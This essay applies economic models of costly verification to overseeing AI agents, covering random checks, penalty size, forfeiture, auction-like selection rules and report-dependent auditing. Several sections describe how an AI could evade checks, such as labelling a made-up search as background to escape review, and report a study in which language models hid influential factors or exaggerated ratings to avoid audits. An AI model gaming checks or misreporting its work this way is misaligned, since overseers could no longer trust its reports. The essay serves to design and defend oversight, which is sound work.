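The bonus scheme does best here. The AI has no reason to lie, and it still gets 1 more reward on average for doing a search than for skipping it. The scheme depends on the AI maximizing its average reward, as Ahmadzadeh and Waizmann assume. In training, an occasional reward of 4 is also a noisier signal than a steady reward of 1, so a model would probably need more examples to learn from it.

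### Who should supply the proof

So far only the overseer has spent resources to find out the truth. Kattwinkel and Preusser let both sides do so. In their main example, a citizen declares some wealth to the state by making an advance payment. The citizen can then make an effort to prove that they have no other wealth, for instance by hiring an auditor. If no proof appears, the state may investigate, and it takes everything if it finds hidden wealth.

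In the arrangement that is best for the state, it combines investigations with refunds that encourage every citizen except the very richest to look for proof. The state never investigates with certainty. It investigates less often as declared wealth rises, and may not investigate the very richest at all.

When a citizen provides proof, the state saves the cost of an investigation. The refund also makes honesty more attractive, because only a citizen who has declared everything can collect it. For poorer citizens the saving matters most, and because the state has to pay the refunds, it encourages less proof than would minimise the two sides' combined costs. Richer citizens have more to hide, so the state encourages them to provide more than the cost-minimising amount.

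By this reasoning, an overseer should reward an AI for supplying evidence about its searches, especially where the AI has most to gain from a lie. But the evidence has to come from something the AI doesn't control. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent usually writes its own log and that nothing else records each action. In one case, the agent's log shows three emails, while an independent email gateway shows four. If the missing email broke the rules, the agent's log would look the same as that of an agent that had followed them. For a literature search, a record kept by the search service would serve the same purpose as the gateway's.

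The overseer also has to decide when to insist on evidence. *When to Request Evidence?* (Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez, 2026) uses the example of liver transplants in the United States. Transplant centres must update the scores of the most seriously ill patients every seven days, and those of other patients at intervals of up to a year, but they may send updates sooner. According to records, centres promptly report changes that raise a patient's priority, but wait until the deadline to report changes that lower it.

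In their model, an agent can take a test without being asked and show the result only if it is good. Where this is a problem, the decision-maker should ask for more evidence when earlier reports favoured the outcome the agent wants. For example, an AI that gained a permission by passing a safety test in March has no reason to volunteer a worse result in June, whereas one that failed in March has a reason to show that it can now pass. Compulsory retests are therefore more useful for the AI that already has the permission.

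### Large penalties in place of frequent checks

The deterrence condition can also hold with very few checks if the penalty is large. This idea comes from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) has the state choose how much to spend on catching offenders and how severely to punish them to minimise society's total loss. Catching a larger share of offenders costs more in police and courts.

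Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gives a simple example of the trade-off between the chance of a fine and its size. A one in ten chance of a $1,000 fine is an expected punishment of $100. A one in a hundred chance of a $10,000 fine is the same expected punishment, but the state has far fewer convictions to pay for. If offenders care only about the expected fine, Becker's formula gives the same threshold as before. His fine corresponds to g + L because it has to take back the offender's gain, g, as well as impose a loss, L.

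Real fines follow this logic to some extent. Das and colleagues mention that China's export control authority fines unlicensed exporters five to ten times their illicit turnover. If turnover measures the exporter's gain, a 10% to 20% chance of detection, depending on the fine, would be enough to remove the expected profit. Virginia charges toll evaders the unpaid toll plus up to $100. With the full $100 fee, a driver dodging a $5 toll would lose money on average if the state caught more than one evasion in 21.

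For the 40 searches, raising L from 4 to 9 halves the checks from eight to four. With an L of 399, the overseer could check one claim per ten batches of 40. Townsend noticed that if there is no limit to how badly off a caught liar can be, checks can become as rare as the lender likes. They can't stop entirely, because then nobody would fear being caught.

The main objection is that agents rarely have that much to lose. In Ahmadzadeh and Waizmann's model the contractor can walk away, and in Kattwinkel and Preusser's the citizen cannot lose more than the wealth the state finds. Once a penalty reaches such a limit, the overseer can only check more often or change the rewards.

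Stigler adds that harsh penalties for small offences can encourage large ones. If the law cuts off a thief's hand for taking $5, the thief may as well take $5,000. He also counts punishing innocent people as a harm. It is unjust, and it weakens deterrence because obeying the law no longer keeps a person safe. An overseer whose checks are sometimes wrong has the same problem, and it gets worse as L rises.

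The severity and frequency of penalties may also affect behaviour differently, even when the average penalty is the same. Becker reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe that changing the probability of conviction has more effect than changing the punishment. His theory can explain this if offenders like taking risks. We would need training experiments to find out whether it also holds for language models.

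### What an AI can lose

The mildest sanction is to reject the false claim. The AI then misses a reward it had not earned, so it loses nothing compared with admitting the truth. L is therefore 0, and the overseer would have to check all 40 claims. If the overseer also rejects work that the AI really did, L becomes positive, but the overseer loses that work.

Taking away permissions can be a larger penalty. An overseer might stop an AI from changing code without approval, or give its future tasks to another system. This works only if the prospect of losing those permissions affects the AI's choices, and the penalty can't be larger than what they are worth to it. If an AI behaves as if it values access to a computer system, the threat of losing that access would do little to deter it a day before a newer model replaces it. The overseer may also hesitate to remove an AI it relies on.

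Deducting reward in training often has a limited effect, however large the deduction, because many training methods rescale rewards or limit how far a single update can change the model. A penalty of 1,000 may have little more effect than a penalty of 10. Rare checks also delay the penalty. If the developer checks one claim in 400, the model will make about 400 false claims, on average, before it is first penalized, and training will have rewarded all but the last.

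A deduction also changes an AI only while it is being trained. After deployment, a deduction recorded in a log has no effect unless the developer later trains the AI on it or the AI already behaves as if deductions mattered.

### Forfeiting the whole report

An overseer can increase the penalty for lying using only ordinary rewards, by withholding the reward for the whole report if it catches a single lie. Suppose that each of the 40 searches is worth 1, that checks never err, and that the AI loses its reward for all 40 if it is caught lying about one.

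If the AI skipped one search and admits this, it earns 39. If it lies, it earns 40 if it isn't caught and nothing if it is, so the threshold is a 1/40 chance of being checked. Checking one of the 40 claims at random leaves the AI indifferent, because lying then also earns 39 on average (40 × 39/40).

Telling more lies does not help the AI. If it skipped k searches and lies about all of them, one random check misses every lie with probability (40 − k)/40. Its average reward is then 40 − k, the same as for honesty. With two random checks, the average falls to (40 − k)(39 − k)/39, which is never more than 40 − k, so no number of lies earns more than honesty. The same holds if the AI admits some skipped searches and lies about the others.

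When the overseer uses all eight checks, an AI that skipped ten searches earns 30 by admitting it and about 3 on average by lying about all ten.

Getting this much honesty from two hours of an expert's time depends on the claims having equal value. Suppose the AI skipped one search worth v to it, and the other 39 are still worth 1 each. If it admits this, it earns 39. If it lies and the overseer makes eight random checks, it earns 39 + v with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. The checks deter the lie as long as 0.8(39 + v) is at most 39, which means v can be no more than 9.75. If v is 20, lying earns the AI 47.2 on average, and the overseer would need to check that claim with a probability of at least 0.34 to deter the lie.

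Checks can deter a more valuable lie if the AI has more to lose. If the AI would also lose its reward for the 60 certified theorems if caught lying, eight checks would deter a lie worth up to 24.75. But the overseer would have to be willing to withhold the reward for 60 theorems it knows are correct.

Forfeiture also punishes honest mistakes harshly. If an AI sincerely reports its searches as complete but is wrong about 2% of them, eight checks will find at least one error about 15% of the time. An overseer that can't tell an error from a lie would then take away everything. If an AI discovers partway through its work that it has submitted a false claim it can't withdraw, it also has less to lose from making another.

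Stigler saw a related weakness in law enforcement. Criminals have a strong incentive to make very few attempts at very large sums, because the more often they offend, the more likely the police are to catch them at least once. In the example, the eight checks have a 92% chance of exposing an AI that lies about ten searches, but only a 20% chance of exposing one that lies once, however much it gains from the lie.

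Random checks with forfeiture therefore work best against an AI that would tell many small lies and has a lot of honest work at stake. An AI that has done almost nothing else of value has little to forfeit. An AI that cares far more about one outcome, such as gaining access to a system, than about its other rewards may accept the risk. If that outcome is worth 1,000 ordinary claims and the AI stands to lose only 39, the overseer has to check the claim with at least 96% probability.

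## Which claims should be checked when there are fewer checks than claims?

Most of the schemes so far spread the overseer's checks evenly over the claims. An overseer can often get more from the same number of checks by choosing which claims to check, and it can base that choice on the AI's own report.

### Letting the agent pick the evidence

Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, study a speaker who wants a listener to accept a request, whether or not it is justified. In one example, a job applicant describes two previous jobs to an employer who has time to interview only one of the former bosses. The employer can punish a lie only by turning the applicant down, so an undeserving applicant loses nothing by claiming to deserve the job.

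We can restate their main numerical example for an AI that submits a program with one score for security and one for reliability. Each score is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the other one is. The AI knows both scores and wants the overseer to accept the program whatever they are. The overseer should accept only if the scores add up to at least 1, but it has time to measure only one.

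Each possible program is a point in a square with sides of length 1, and a diagonal separates the good half from the bad half. An overseer that measures nothing is wrong with probability 1/2, because the AI would call any program good. If the overseer always measures security and accepts programs that score at least 1/2, it wrongly accepts some secure programs that are too unreliable and wrongly rejects some less secure ones that are reliable enough to make up for it. Each kind of mistake fills a triangle with two sides of length 1/2 and an area of 1/8, so the error probability is 1/4.

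The overseer can do better by asking the AI which score to measure and accepting the program if that score is at least some level z. It then wrongly rejects good programs with both scores below z. These fill a triangle with two sides of 2z − 1. It wrongly accepts programs with one score above z and the other so low that the sum is below 1. These fill two triangles, each with two sides of 1 − z. The total error probability is

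(2z − 1)²/2 + (1 − z)².

The slope of this expression is 6z − 4, so the error is smallest at z = 2/3. Each of the three triangles then has an area of 1/18, and the error probability is 1/6. The overseer still rejects a program that is good enough, with scores of 0.6 on both counts, and accepts one that is not good enough, with scores of 0.7 and 0.2.

No other rule does better, however the overseer uses what the AI says. Suppose a good program scores 0.6 on both security and reliability. One bad program has the same security but a reliability of only 0.3, and another has the same reliability but a security of only 0.3. Suppose also that some statement gets the good program accepted. If the overseer responds to that statement by measuring security, an AI with the first bad program can make the same statement and pass. If the overseer measures reliability, an AI with the second bad program can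 do so. The error probabilities for the three programs therefore add up to at least 1. Glazer and Rubinstein call this the L-principle, because the three points form an L in the square of possible scores. They then divide the square into separate L's and show that these force a total error of at least 1/6.

Random checks don't help in this example. If the AI states both scores and the overseer measures one at random, the error probability is still 1/4. Random checks do help in other examples. Suppose a program has three modules, each equally likely to work or fail, and is acceptable if at least two work. The overseer can ask the AI to name two working modules and test one of them at random. If only one module works, the AI can still get the program accepted half the time, so the error probability is 3/16. Without randomness, the lowest error probability the overseer can achieve is 1/4.

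For two scores, Glazer and Rubinstein show that the overseer needs no randomness beyond a fair coin, and that the best rule has an error probability of at most 1/3. The second result follows from comparing two simple rules. If a share δ of programs is good, rejecting everything gives an error probability of δ. Checking one of the two claimed scores at random gives an error probability of at most (1 − δ)/2, since good programs always pass and bad ones pass at most half the time. The smaller of the two cannot exceed 1/3.

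### When one random check reveals everything

An overseer that can give graded rewards, rather than only accept or reject, may be able to learn much more from a single check. In *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, Carroll and Egorov (2019) consider a job candidate who wants a firm to think that the sum of his maths and coding skills is as high as possible. The firm can learn both skill levels exactly even though it can test only one.

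Suppose an AI's program scores 0.6 for security and 0.3 for reliability, and the AI's reward is the total score the overseer infers. The overseer asks the AI for security's share of the total, p, then measures security with probability p and reliability with probability 1 − p. The honest answer is 2/3. If the overseer measures security, it finds 0.6, divides by 2/3 and infers a total of 0.9. If it measures reliability, it finds 0.3, divides by 1/3 and again infers 0.9.

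An AI that answered 1/2 instead would appear to have a total of 1.2 if the overseer measured security and 0.6 if it measured reliability, which is still 0.9 on average. The same is true of any p between 0 and 1. With scores x and y, the average is

p × x/p + (1 − p) × y/(1 − p) = x + y.

The AI cannot gain by misreporting, so an overseer with one check can learn both scores.

More generally, if the reward is a sum of separate amounts for separate claims, the overseer should check each claim with a probability proportional to its share of the total. This improves on the earlier forfeiture scheme, in which eight evenly spread checks could not deter a lie about a search worth 20 when the other 39 were worth 1 each. Suppose the overseer makes only one check. The 40 claims are worth 59 in total, so it picks the valuable claim with probability 20/59 and each of the others with probability 1/59.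 An AI that lies about claims worth s in total keeps the full 59 only if the check misses those claims, which happens with probability (59 − s)/59. Its average reward is therefore 59 − s, the same as if it had admitted the truth. A second check drawn in the same way would make honesty strictly better.

Carroll and Egorov also give the exact condition under which one check is enough. Let V(a) be the AI's reward when the overseer is certain that its type is a, where a lists its score on each part of the work. V never falls when a score rises, and V is 0 when every score is 0. With two parts, the overseer can learn everything if and only if, for all scores,

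V(a₁, a₂) ≤ V(a₁, 0) + V(0, a₂).

The reason is that the overseer has to deter AIs that are good at only one part. An AI with scores (a₁, 0) could claim (a₁, a₂) and get away with it whenever the overseer checked the first part. To deter this, the overseer can check the first part with probability at most V(a₁, 0)/V(a₁, a₂), even if a failed check brings the lowest possible reward. By the same argument, it can check the second part with probability at most V(0, a₂)/V(a₁, a₂). The two probabilities have to add up to 1, which is possible only if the condition holds.

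With more parts, the overseer also has to deter AIs that are good at several parts but not all. For any set S of parts, let a_S be the type that has the same scores as a on the parts in S and 0 on the rest. Give each set a weight λ_S of zero or more, so that for every part, the weights of the sets containing it add up to 1. The overseer can learn everything if and only if, for every type a and every such choice of weights,

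V(a) ≤ Σ λ_S V(a_S).

Suppose a program with one or two working modules earns 1 and a program with all three earns 2. If each pair of modules has a weight of 1/2, the right-hand side is 1.5 and the condition fails. An AI with two working modules can double its reward by claiming three, so the overseer would have to check the broken module at least half the time. Because the overseer doesn't know which module is broken, it would have to check each of the three that often, which it cannot do with a single check.

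The condition holds if each part adds less to the reward when the other parts are better. For example, if the reward depends only on the better of two scores, the overseer can measure whichever one the AI says is higher. The condition fails if the parts are strict complements, as when the reward depends only on the worse of the two scores. An AI with scores of 1 and 0 would then want to claim 1 and 1, and so would an AI with scores of 0 and 1. To deter both, the overseer would have to check both parts for certain.

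Much of the work an AI might do is of this second kind. A long proof is worth little if one lemma is false, and a program with one security hole is not secure. The accept-or-reject decision in Glazer and Rubinstein's example also fails the condition, because a program with scores of 0.5 and 0.5 is accepted, while one with 0.5 and 0 is not. Carroll and Egorov take the reward as given, but a developer who sets rewards in training could reward each part separately. One check would then reveal more, but the AI would have less reason to make all the parts work together.

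Their scheme also doesn't depend on how likely each type of AI is, so the overseer needs to know only how the reward depends on its beliefs. The version in which the AI chooses p tolerates small mistakes. If the AI slightly misjudges its own scores, the overseer's estimate is slightly off, whereas a rule that treats every mismatch as a lie would give the AI nothing.

### Choosing between several proposals

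Checks can also help an overseer choose between agents. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) considers a funder who has a single good, such as a research grant, to give to one of several agents. Each agent knows how much the funder would gain by choosing it, but cares only about being chosen. The funder can learn any agent's value by paying for a check, but cannot charge or fine anyone.

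Suppose three AIs each propose a plan for the same project. Each plan's value to the overseer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, independent of the others. A check costs 8. If the overseer never checks, every AI will claim 100, and the overseer gets a plan worth 50 on average. If it always checks the highest report and rejects a liar, the AIs have no reason to lie, and the overseer gets the best plan, worth 75 on average, or 67 after the cost of the check.

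The overseer can do slightly better with what Ben-Porath and colleagues call a favoured-agent mechanism. Before it hears any reports, it names one favoured agent and sets a threshold. If every other agent's reported value, minus the cost of checking that agent, is below the threshold, the favoured agent wins and the overseer checks nobody. Otherwise, the overseer checks the agent whose reported value minus checking cost is highest. That agent wins if the check confirms its report and loses if not. Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that every optimal mechanism is essentially either one of these or a random choice between several of them.

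Chen, Hu and Yang (2022), in *Information Design in Allocation with Costly Verification*, restate the formula behind the threshold. It uses a value t* that satisfies

E[t] = E[max(t, t*)] − c,

where t is the value of the favoured agent's plan, E denotes an average and c is the cost of a check. The left-hand side is what the overseer gets on average by accepting the favoured plan unchecked. The right-hand side is what it gets by taking the better of that plan and a rival worth t*, and paying for a check. In the example, t* is 40. The better of the favoured plan and a plan worth 40 is worth 58 on average, and subtracting the cost of 8 leaves 50, the average value of the favoured plan alone. The threshold is t* − c, or 32, so a rival has to report more than 40 to trigger a check.

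If A is the favoured agent, the rule works as follows for three sets of reports.

| A's report | B's report | C's report | What the overseer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38 | 20 | Chooses A without a check |
| 90 | 45 | 20 | Checks A, and chooses it if the report is true |
| 55 | 70 | 20 | Checks B, and chooses it if the report is true |

The apparent waste in the first row gives A a reason to admit that its plan is worth only 5. If the overseer chose B whenever A admitted this, A would stop doing so.

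Under this rule, no AI gains by misreporting, even if it knows exactly what the others have reported. B and C can win only after a check, which would expose a false report. A, the favoured agent, can win without a check only when both rivals report 40 or less, and then its own report makes no difference. If either rival reports more than 40, A also has to pass a check to win.

On average, the overseer gets 67.6, compared with 67 if it always checks. The advantage is larger when checks cost more. At a cost of 30, the overseer gets 54 from the best favoured-agent mechanism, 45 from always checking and 50 from never checking. At that cost, the overseer checks only when a rival reports more than about 77, which happens 40% of the time.

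Ben-Porath and colleagues find that an agent is more likely to be favoured if its plans tend to be more valuable, if their value varies less, or if the agent costs more to check. The last condition should worry an overseer of AI systems, because it gives the benefit of the doubt to the system whose work is hardest to verify. That could encourage AIs to produce work that is hard to verify.

### When the number of checks is fixed

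An overseer with a fixed budget of eight expert hours cannot buy another, even if it would be useful. *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2024) studies a version of this problem with several identical objects to allocate and a fixed number of free checks, which is smaller than the number of objects. One of its examples has three agents, two objects and one check.

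We can apply it to the three AIs by supposing that the overseer will carry out two of their plans. On average, two plans chosen at random are worth 100 in total, and the best two are worth 125. A simple way to use the one check is to check the highest report, accept that plan if the report is true, and pick the second plan at random from the other two. This gives 112.5 on average. It also deters lying more than necessary, because an AI that gets the top spot by lying is certain to be caught and loses its chance in the lottery.

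Erlanson and Kleiner use this slack to award more places on merit. In this example, their formulas give two cutoffs, about 35 and 45. An AI that reports more than 45 wins a place on merit if its report is one of the two highest, while an AI that reports between 35 and 45 does so only if its report is the highest. The overseer checks one of the AIs that won on merit, and an AI caught lying gets nothing. The overseer then fills any remaining places by lottery, which gives an AI with a poor plan about a 35% chance of being chosen overall. The average total is 122.3, so a single check provides almost 90% of the improvement that full knowledge would give over random choice.

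The lottery gives an AI with a poor plan a 35% chance of winning a place if it is honest, and it loses that chance if it is caught lying. This penalty exists only because the overseer is willing to accept some plans that it knows are poor. An AI that falsely claims 100 wins a place unless the overseer checks it, so the overseer must check claims of 100 at least 65% of the time to make lying no more likely to succeed than honesty. This is the same deterrence condition as before, with a g of 0.65 and an L of 0.35.

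However, honesty is more fragile under this rule than under a favoured-agent mechanism. If an AI with a poor plan knows that both of its rivals will report more than 45, it knows the lottery will have no places left, so it may as well lie and hope to escape the check. The rule therefore works only if the AIs are unsure about each other's plans, and several copies of one model that can see the same files may not be.

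The overseer may also have to decide on each plan as it arrives. *Optimal Sequential Assignment with Capacity Constrained Verification* (Taori, 2026) analyses this case, again with more places than checks. When an AI arrives, the overseer can compare the value it reports for its plan with the value of saving one place and one check for later. If the reported value is higher, the overseer checks the report and accepts the plan if the report is true.

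With three AIs, two places and one check, the cutoff for the first AI is 50. If the overseer turns it away, the other two AIs get both places, for an average total of 100. If the overseer checks and accepts the first plan, one place is left for an unchecked plan worth 50 on average. The first AI reports more than 50 half the time, and its plan is then worth 75 on average. The overseer therefore gets 125 half the time and 100 the other half, or 112.5 on average. That is about 10 less than it would get by comparing all three reports before deciding, so an overseer should collect claims into batches when it can.

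The overseer could also accept the first plan unchecked and save the check for the last two AIs. The first plan is then worth 50 on average, and the best use of the check gives 62.5, for the same total of 112.5. Taori proves that whenever places outnumber checks, the overseer does equally well by accepting the next plan unchecked or by checking it if the report is above the cutoff. It will have to fill some places without checking in any case, and it doesn't matter whether it does so early or late. Once there are only as many checks as places, accepting a plan unchecked wastes a check, so the overseer should use the cutoff. The cutoff is higher when more AIs are still to come, and lower when the overseer has more places or more checks left.

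Brzustowski and Erlanson find a related rule for resources that an overseer can divide, such as computing time. Each agent can take a basic amount without risking an audit, even if it needs less. Agents that ask for more enter a pool for random audits. Those that pass an audit get everything they asked for, those caught lying get nothing, and those that aren't audited get less than they asked for, so an honest agent in the pool is better off if it is audited. They also show that as the number of agents grows, the best rule for a fixed number of audits approaches the best rule for when each audit has a cost. The difference between a fixed budget and a cost per check may therefore not matter much to an overseer with thousands of AI claims.

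### Permission to go further

An overseer can also let the AI decide when a check is worthwhile. Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, study an agent that knows the right level of spending but prefers to spend more, like a manager with a budget. They show that if checks are cheap enough, the best rule is a threshold with an escape clause. The agent may spend any amount up to the threshold without asking. If the right amount is far enough above the threshold, the agent can request a check, and the principal then allows exactly that amount.

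The earlier example of an AI that carries out repairs, with right sizes spread evenly between 0 and 1, fits this model. For an AI with a bias of 0.35 that is capable of repairs of any size, the best cap without checks was 0.65, with an average loss of 0.065. Suppose that a check reveals the right size and adds 0.04 to the overseer's loss. Among rules with a threshold and an escape clause, the best one lets the AI carry out repairs of up to 0.2 freely and allows a check only if the right size is at least 0.4. The average loss, including the loss from checks, falls to 0.029. If the right size is 0.3, the AI is limited to 0.2, because the error adds less to the overseer's loss than a check would.

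The threshold is much lower than the old cap because the AI now has another way to get permission for a large repair. In this example, it would use that route for 60% of repairs. If checks cost more, Halac and Yared find that the principal may prefer to check only medium-sized requests and let the agent go further without a check. This requires fewer checks, but the principal must tolerate some overspending and stick to decisions it would later like to change.

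### What these rules take for granted

Under all of these rules, the overseer checks a claim only if the result could change what it does next. It does not check a plan that would lose anyway, a module that the AI admits is broken, or a repair small enough to need no permission. Similarly, suppose ten of the 40 literature searches support a statement that a result is new, and the overseer will publish the result only if that statement is true. The other 30 support background remarks that it would keep in any case. If it spends all eight hours on the ten, it checks each with a probability of 0.8, and the penalty needed to deter a lie about a claim worth 1 falls from 4 to 0.25. But an AI that learns this can make up the other 30 without risk, so the overseer has to be sure that it doesn't need them.

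Most of the rules also require the overseer to know, before it hears any reports, how likely different values are. In *Distributionally Robust Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, Bayrak, Koçyiğit and colleagues (2022) call this assumption unrealistic and look for rules that give the best average result under the worst distribution that fits what the overseer knows. They find that favoured-agent mechanisms are still among the best, but the threshold no longer depends on the cost of a check. The next table applies their thresholds to the three AIs competing for one project, with a cost of 8 for each check. The last column shows the overseer's average result if the values are in fact evenly spread and independent.

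| What the overseer knows about the values | Rival's report needed to trigger a check | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| The full distribution | Above 40 | 67.6 |
| Only the range, 0 to 100 | Above 8 | 67.1 |
| The range, the average of 50, and that the values are independent | Above 58 | 66.9 |
| The range and the average of 50 | Never | 50 |

In the last case, the overseer has to allow for all three values rising and falling together. Checks would then cost money without finding a better plan, so the cautious choice is to pick one AI and never check. Chen and colleagues reach the same conclusion. In the other rows, the overseer loses less than 1 point by not knowing the distribution. An overseer that is unsure how good the plans are might therefore do better to check a little too often than to plan for the worst case in the last row. It could also learn from its checks, an approach that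 *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025) develops for agents whose distributions are unknown.

The best rule also depends on when the check happens and how large the penalty can be. In the models of Ben-Porath and colleagues and of Erlanson and Kleiner, the check comes before the decision, and an agent caught lying gets nothing. But an overseer may learn what a plan is worth only after the AI has carried it out. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, study how to award a prize when the winner's claim is checked afterwards and the penalty for lying is limited. With many competitors, the best rule shortlists everyone above a threshold and a fraction of those below it, then picks the winner at random from the shortlist. An overseer using this rule gives up on finding the best plan and shortlists some poor ones,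 because the limited penalty would otherwise be too weak to keep the AIs honest.

All these models also assume that a check reveals the truth, which is doubtful when the checker is an expert with one hour to repeat a literature search.

Finally, most of the models assume that the agent always wants the overseer to think well of it. Carroll and Egorov relax this assumption, and their results still hold if lying is merely somewhat bad for the agent. But they also consider a job candidate who has to work harder after being hired if he has exaggerated his skill, and who can relax if the firm underestimates him. If the extra effort needed to live up to a better reputation outweighs the extra pay, a highly skilled candidate prefers to look less skilled, and the firm can no longer learn everything from one test. Similarly, an AI that would rather look weak would make modest claims, and an overseer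 that checked only the most ambitious claims would never check that AI's claims.

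## Can AI agents lower their chance of being checked by what they report?

If an overseer uses an AI's report to decide what to check, the AI has some control over what gets checked. Suppose the AI labels each of its 40 literature searches as central to the result or as background, and the overseer spends all eight expert hours on the central ones. If the AI made up a search, it can label that search as background, and no expert will look at it.

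A checking rule is report-dependent if the agent's report changes the probability of a check. Under a report-independent rule, such as drawing eight of the 40 searches at random, the AI's labels don't affect which searches are checked. Many of the rules in the previous two sections depend on the report and still deter lying, because a report that avoids a check also earns the agent less. An AI that admits it skipped a search avoids a check on it but gets no credit for it. If background searches earn full credit, however, the AI can label a search as background and avoid a check without losing credit.

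The overseer could reward background searches less. But sometimes it only wants accurate information and has no reason to reward one answer more than another.

### Rating what influenced an answer

*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a case of this kind. A language model answers a question, then rates from 0 to 1 how much each part of the input, or factor, influenced its answer. In one example, the model predicts which of two candidates will get a job, and the factors include the candidates' race, gender, age and punctuality, and the job's requirements.

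The overseer can test a factor by replacing it, leaving everything else unchanged, and asking the question again. A factor's true influence, Δ, is the probability that such a replacement changes the answer. The overseer tries a few replacements (three by default) and estimates Δ as d, the fraction that changed the answer. Each replacement requires another call to the model, so an overseer with a limited budget can test only some of the factors.

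If the model rated a tested factor r, its score for that factor is −(r − d)². Untested factors score 0, which is also the best possible score for a tested one.

A scoring rule is proper if an honest report gets the highest average score. To see when this one is proper, note that d equals Δ on average but varies by chance. With n replacements, the average penalty for a tested factor is

(r − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ)/n.

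The first term is the model's error. The second comes from the small number of replacements and does not depend on what the model reports. If the overseer tests the factor with a fixed probability q, the average penalty is q times this sum, which is smallest when r equals Δ. Honest reporting therefore minimizes the average penalty for every factor the overseer might test.

### Why the score rewards silence

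It might seem sensible to concentrate the tests on the factors that the model rates as important. If the overseer has k tests, it could test each factor with probability

q = k × r/(sum of all the ratings).

But q now depends on r, so a lower rating reduces the chance of a penalty as well as changing its size. A factor rated 0 is never tested, so the model receives no penalty for it. An honest rating brings some penalty on average whenever Δ is strictly between 0 and 1, because d will often differ from Δ by chance.

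For example, suppose two factors each have an influence of 0.5, and the overseer can test one of them. With three replacements, the average penalty for an honest rating is 0.25/3, or about 0.083. If the model instead rates both factors at 0, Zhang and colleagues assume the overseer tests nothing, so the model gets a perfect score.

The incentive to hide a factor comes entirely from noise in the tests. In the hiring example, every factor changes the answer either always or never, so an honest report also scores 0, and the model neither gains nor loses by hiding one.

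Dropping the assumption that an all-zero report brings no tests would not solve the problem, even though that assumption seems to favor the model. If the overseer always uses its tests, the model can give a rating of 0.01 to a factor that it knows has no influence, and 0 to everything else. The formula then assigns every test to that one factor, with a penalty of only 0.0001 per test.

An overseer might try to discourage silence with a completeness bonus for each tested factor that the model rated above 0. With a bonus of 0.25, rating a factor with no influence at r adds 0.25 − r² to the model's score whenever the overseer tests that factor. The model gains from any such rating between 0 and 0.5, so it exaggerates. In Zhang and colleagues' version of the hiring example, a model that maximizes its score gives ratings of about 0.39 to two factors that had no influence. Ahmadzadeh and Waizmann's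 contractor lacks this incentive because it gets its bonus only if an inspection confirms its report.

### A floor under every probability

The simplest repair is to choose the tests without looking at the ratings. Zhang and colleagues show that a compromise also works against complete silence. The overseer sets aside a fraction α of its tests and spreads them evenly over all m factors, then allocates the rest by rating:

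q = αk/m + (1 − α)k × r/(sum of all the ratings).

The first term is a floor that the model cannot lower. The total number of tests stays the same. The table gives the model's average score in the example with two factors and one test.

| Checking rule | Honest ratings (0.5 and 0.5) | Both ratings 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of the report | −0.083 | −0.333 |
| Proportional to the ratings | −0.083 | 0 |
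| Proportional, with a 10% floor | −0.083 | −0.033 |
| Proportional, with a 30% floor | −0.083 | −0.100 |

In this example, the floor must exceed 25% before an agent does better by reporting honestly than by staying silent. This is a hard case because a factor with an influence of 0.5 gives the noisiest results. If the overseer tried ten replacements instead of three, a floor of just over 9% would be enough. In general, more precise tests reduce the necessary floor.

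Even when the floor rules out complete silence, the model can still gain from small distortions. Suppose one factor has an influence of 1 and the other 0.5, the floor is 25%, and each test uses three replacements. The model then does best by rating the second factor at about 0.46. Lowering the rating slightly adds almost nothing to the squared error, but it moves some tests to the factor that carries no noise. Zhang and colleagues prove only that honesty beats complete silence, although with a floor of at least 10% it also beat the partial distortions they tried numerically. An overseer that needs exact ratings should make all its tests independent of the report.

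The same idea applies to the 40 searches. If the AI labels ten of them central, the overseer could spend six hours on those and two on random checks of the 30 background searches. Each background search then has a one in 15 chance of being checked, and a penalty of 14 would deter a lie worth 1. If the overseer never checked background searches, no penalty would deter that lie.

### Calculated incentives and real models

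Zhang and colleagues first tested the theory on a simulated agent that works out its best report. They gave it influence estimates from 4,000 cases, in which five models each answered 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. The benchmarks were BBQ (questions that test for social bias), GSM8K (school maths problems), HotpotQA (questions that require facts from several paragraphs) and StrategyQA (yes/no questions that require several facts). Three of the models were from Alibaba's Qwen series and two from DeepSeek.

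| Checking rule | Factors hidden | Factors exaggerated | Factors rated truthfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the ratings | 36.9% | 0% | 63.1% |
| Proportional, with a bonus | 0.4% | 63.1% | 36.5% |
| Independent of the report | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 63.1% in the first row probably overstates how well proportional testing works. With a bonus, the agent exaggerated exactly the same share of factors, and the bonus gives it a reason to exaggerate factors that had no influence. So the truthful ratings in the first row were probably zeros for factors that had no influence, while the agent hid nearly all those that had some.

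A 10% floor raised the share of truthful ratings to about 98%. Two other proper scoring rules gave similar results on a subsample of 600 cases, so the problem does not depend on squaring the errors. Always testing the factors with the highest ratings also led the agent to hide a sizeable share of them.

This simulation confirms the calculations, but a real model might not make them. Zhang and colleagues gave the five language models a list of possible reports, such as the truthful one, one with every factor at 0 and one with every factor rated highly. They told the models how the overseer would choose its tests and asked them to maximize their expected reward. When the list also included each report's expected reward, the models almost always chose silence under proportional testing and the truth under independent testing.

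In the other version, the models had to work out the rewards from the description of the rule. They adapted to the rule much less and chose the truthful report much less often. The first version required little more than finding the largest number in a list, so it shows that the models will follow an incentive they can see, but not that they would look for one. The second version is closer to ordinary use, and its results suggest that announcing a good checking rule may not be enough to get honest reports from current models.

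In a third experiment, the models played repeatedly and saw their scores. Under proportional testing, they hid more factors and their ratings were less accurate. The difference was clearer when the two strongest models, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, played 20 rounds with a running total. Zhang and colleagues treat these results as evidence of the effect's direction, not as proof that the models had settled on their best strategy.

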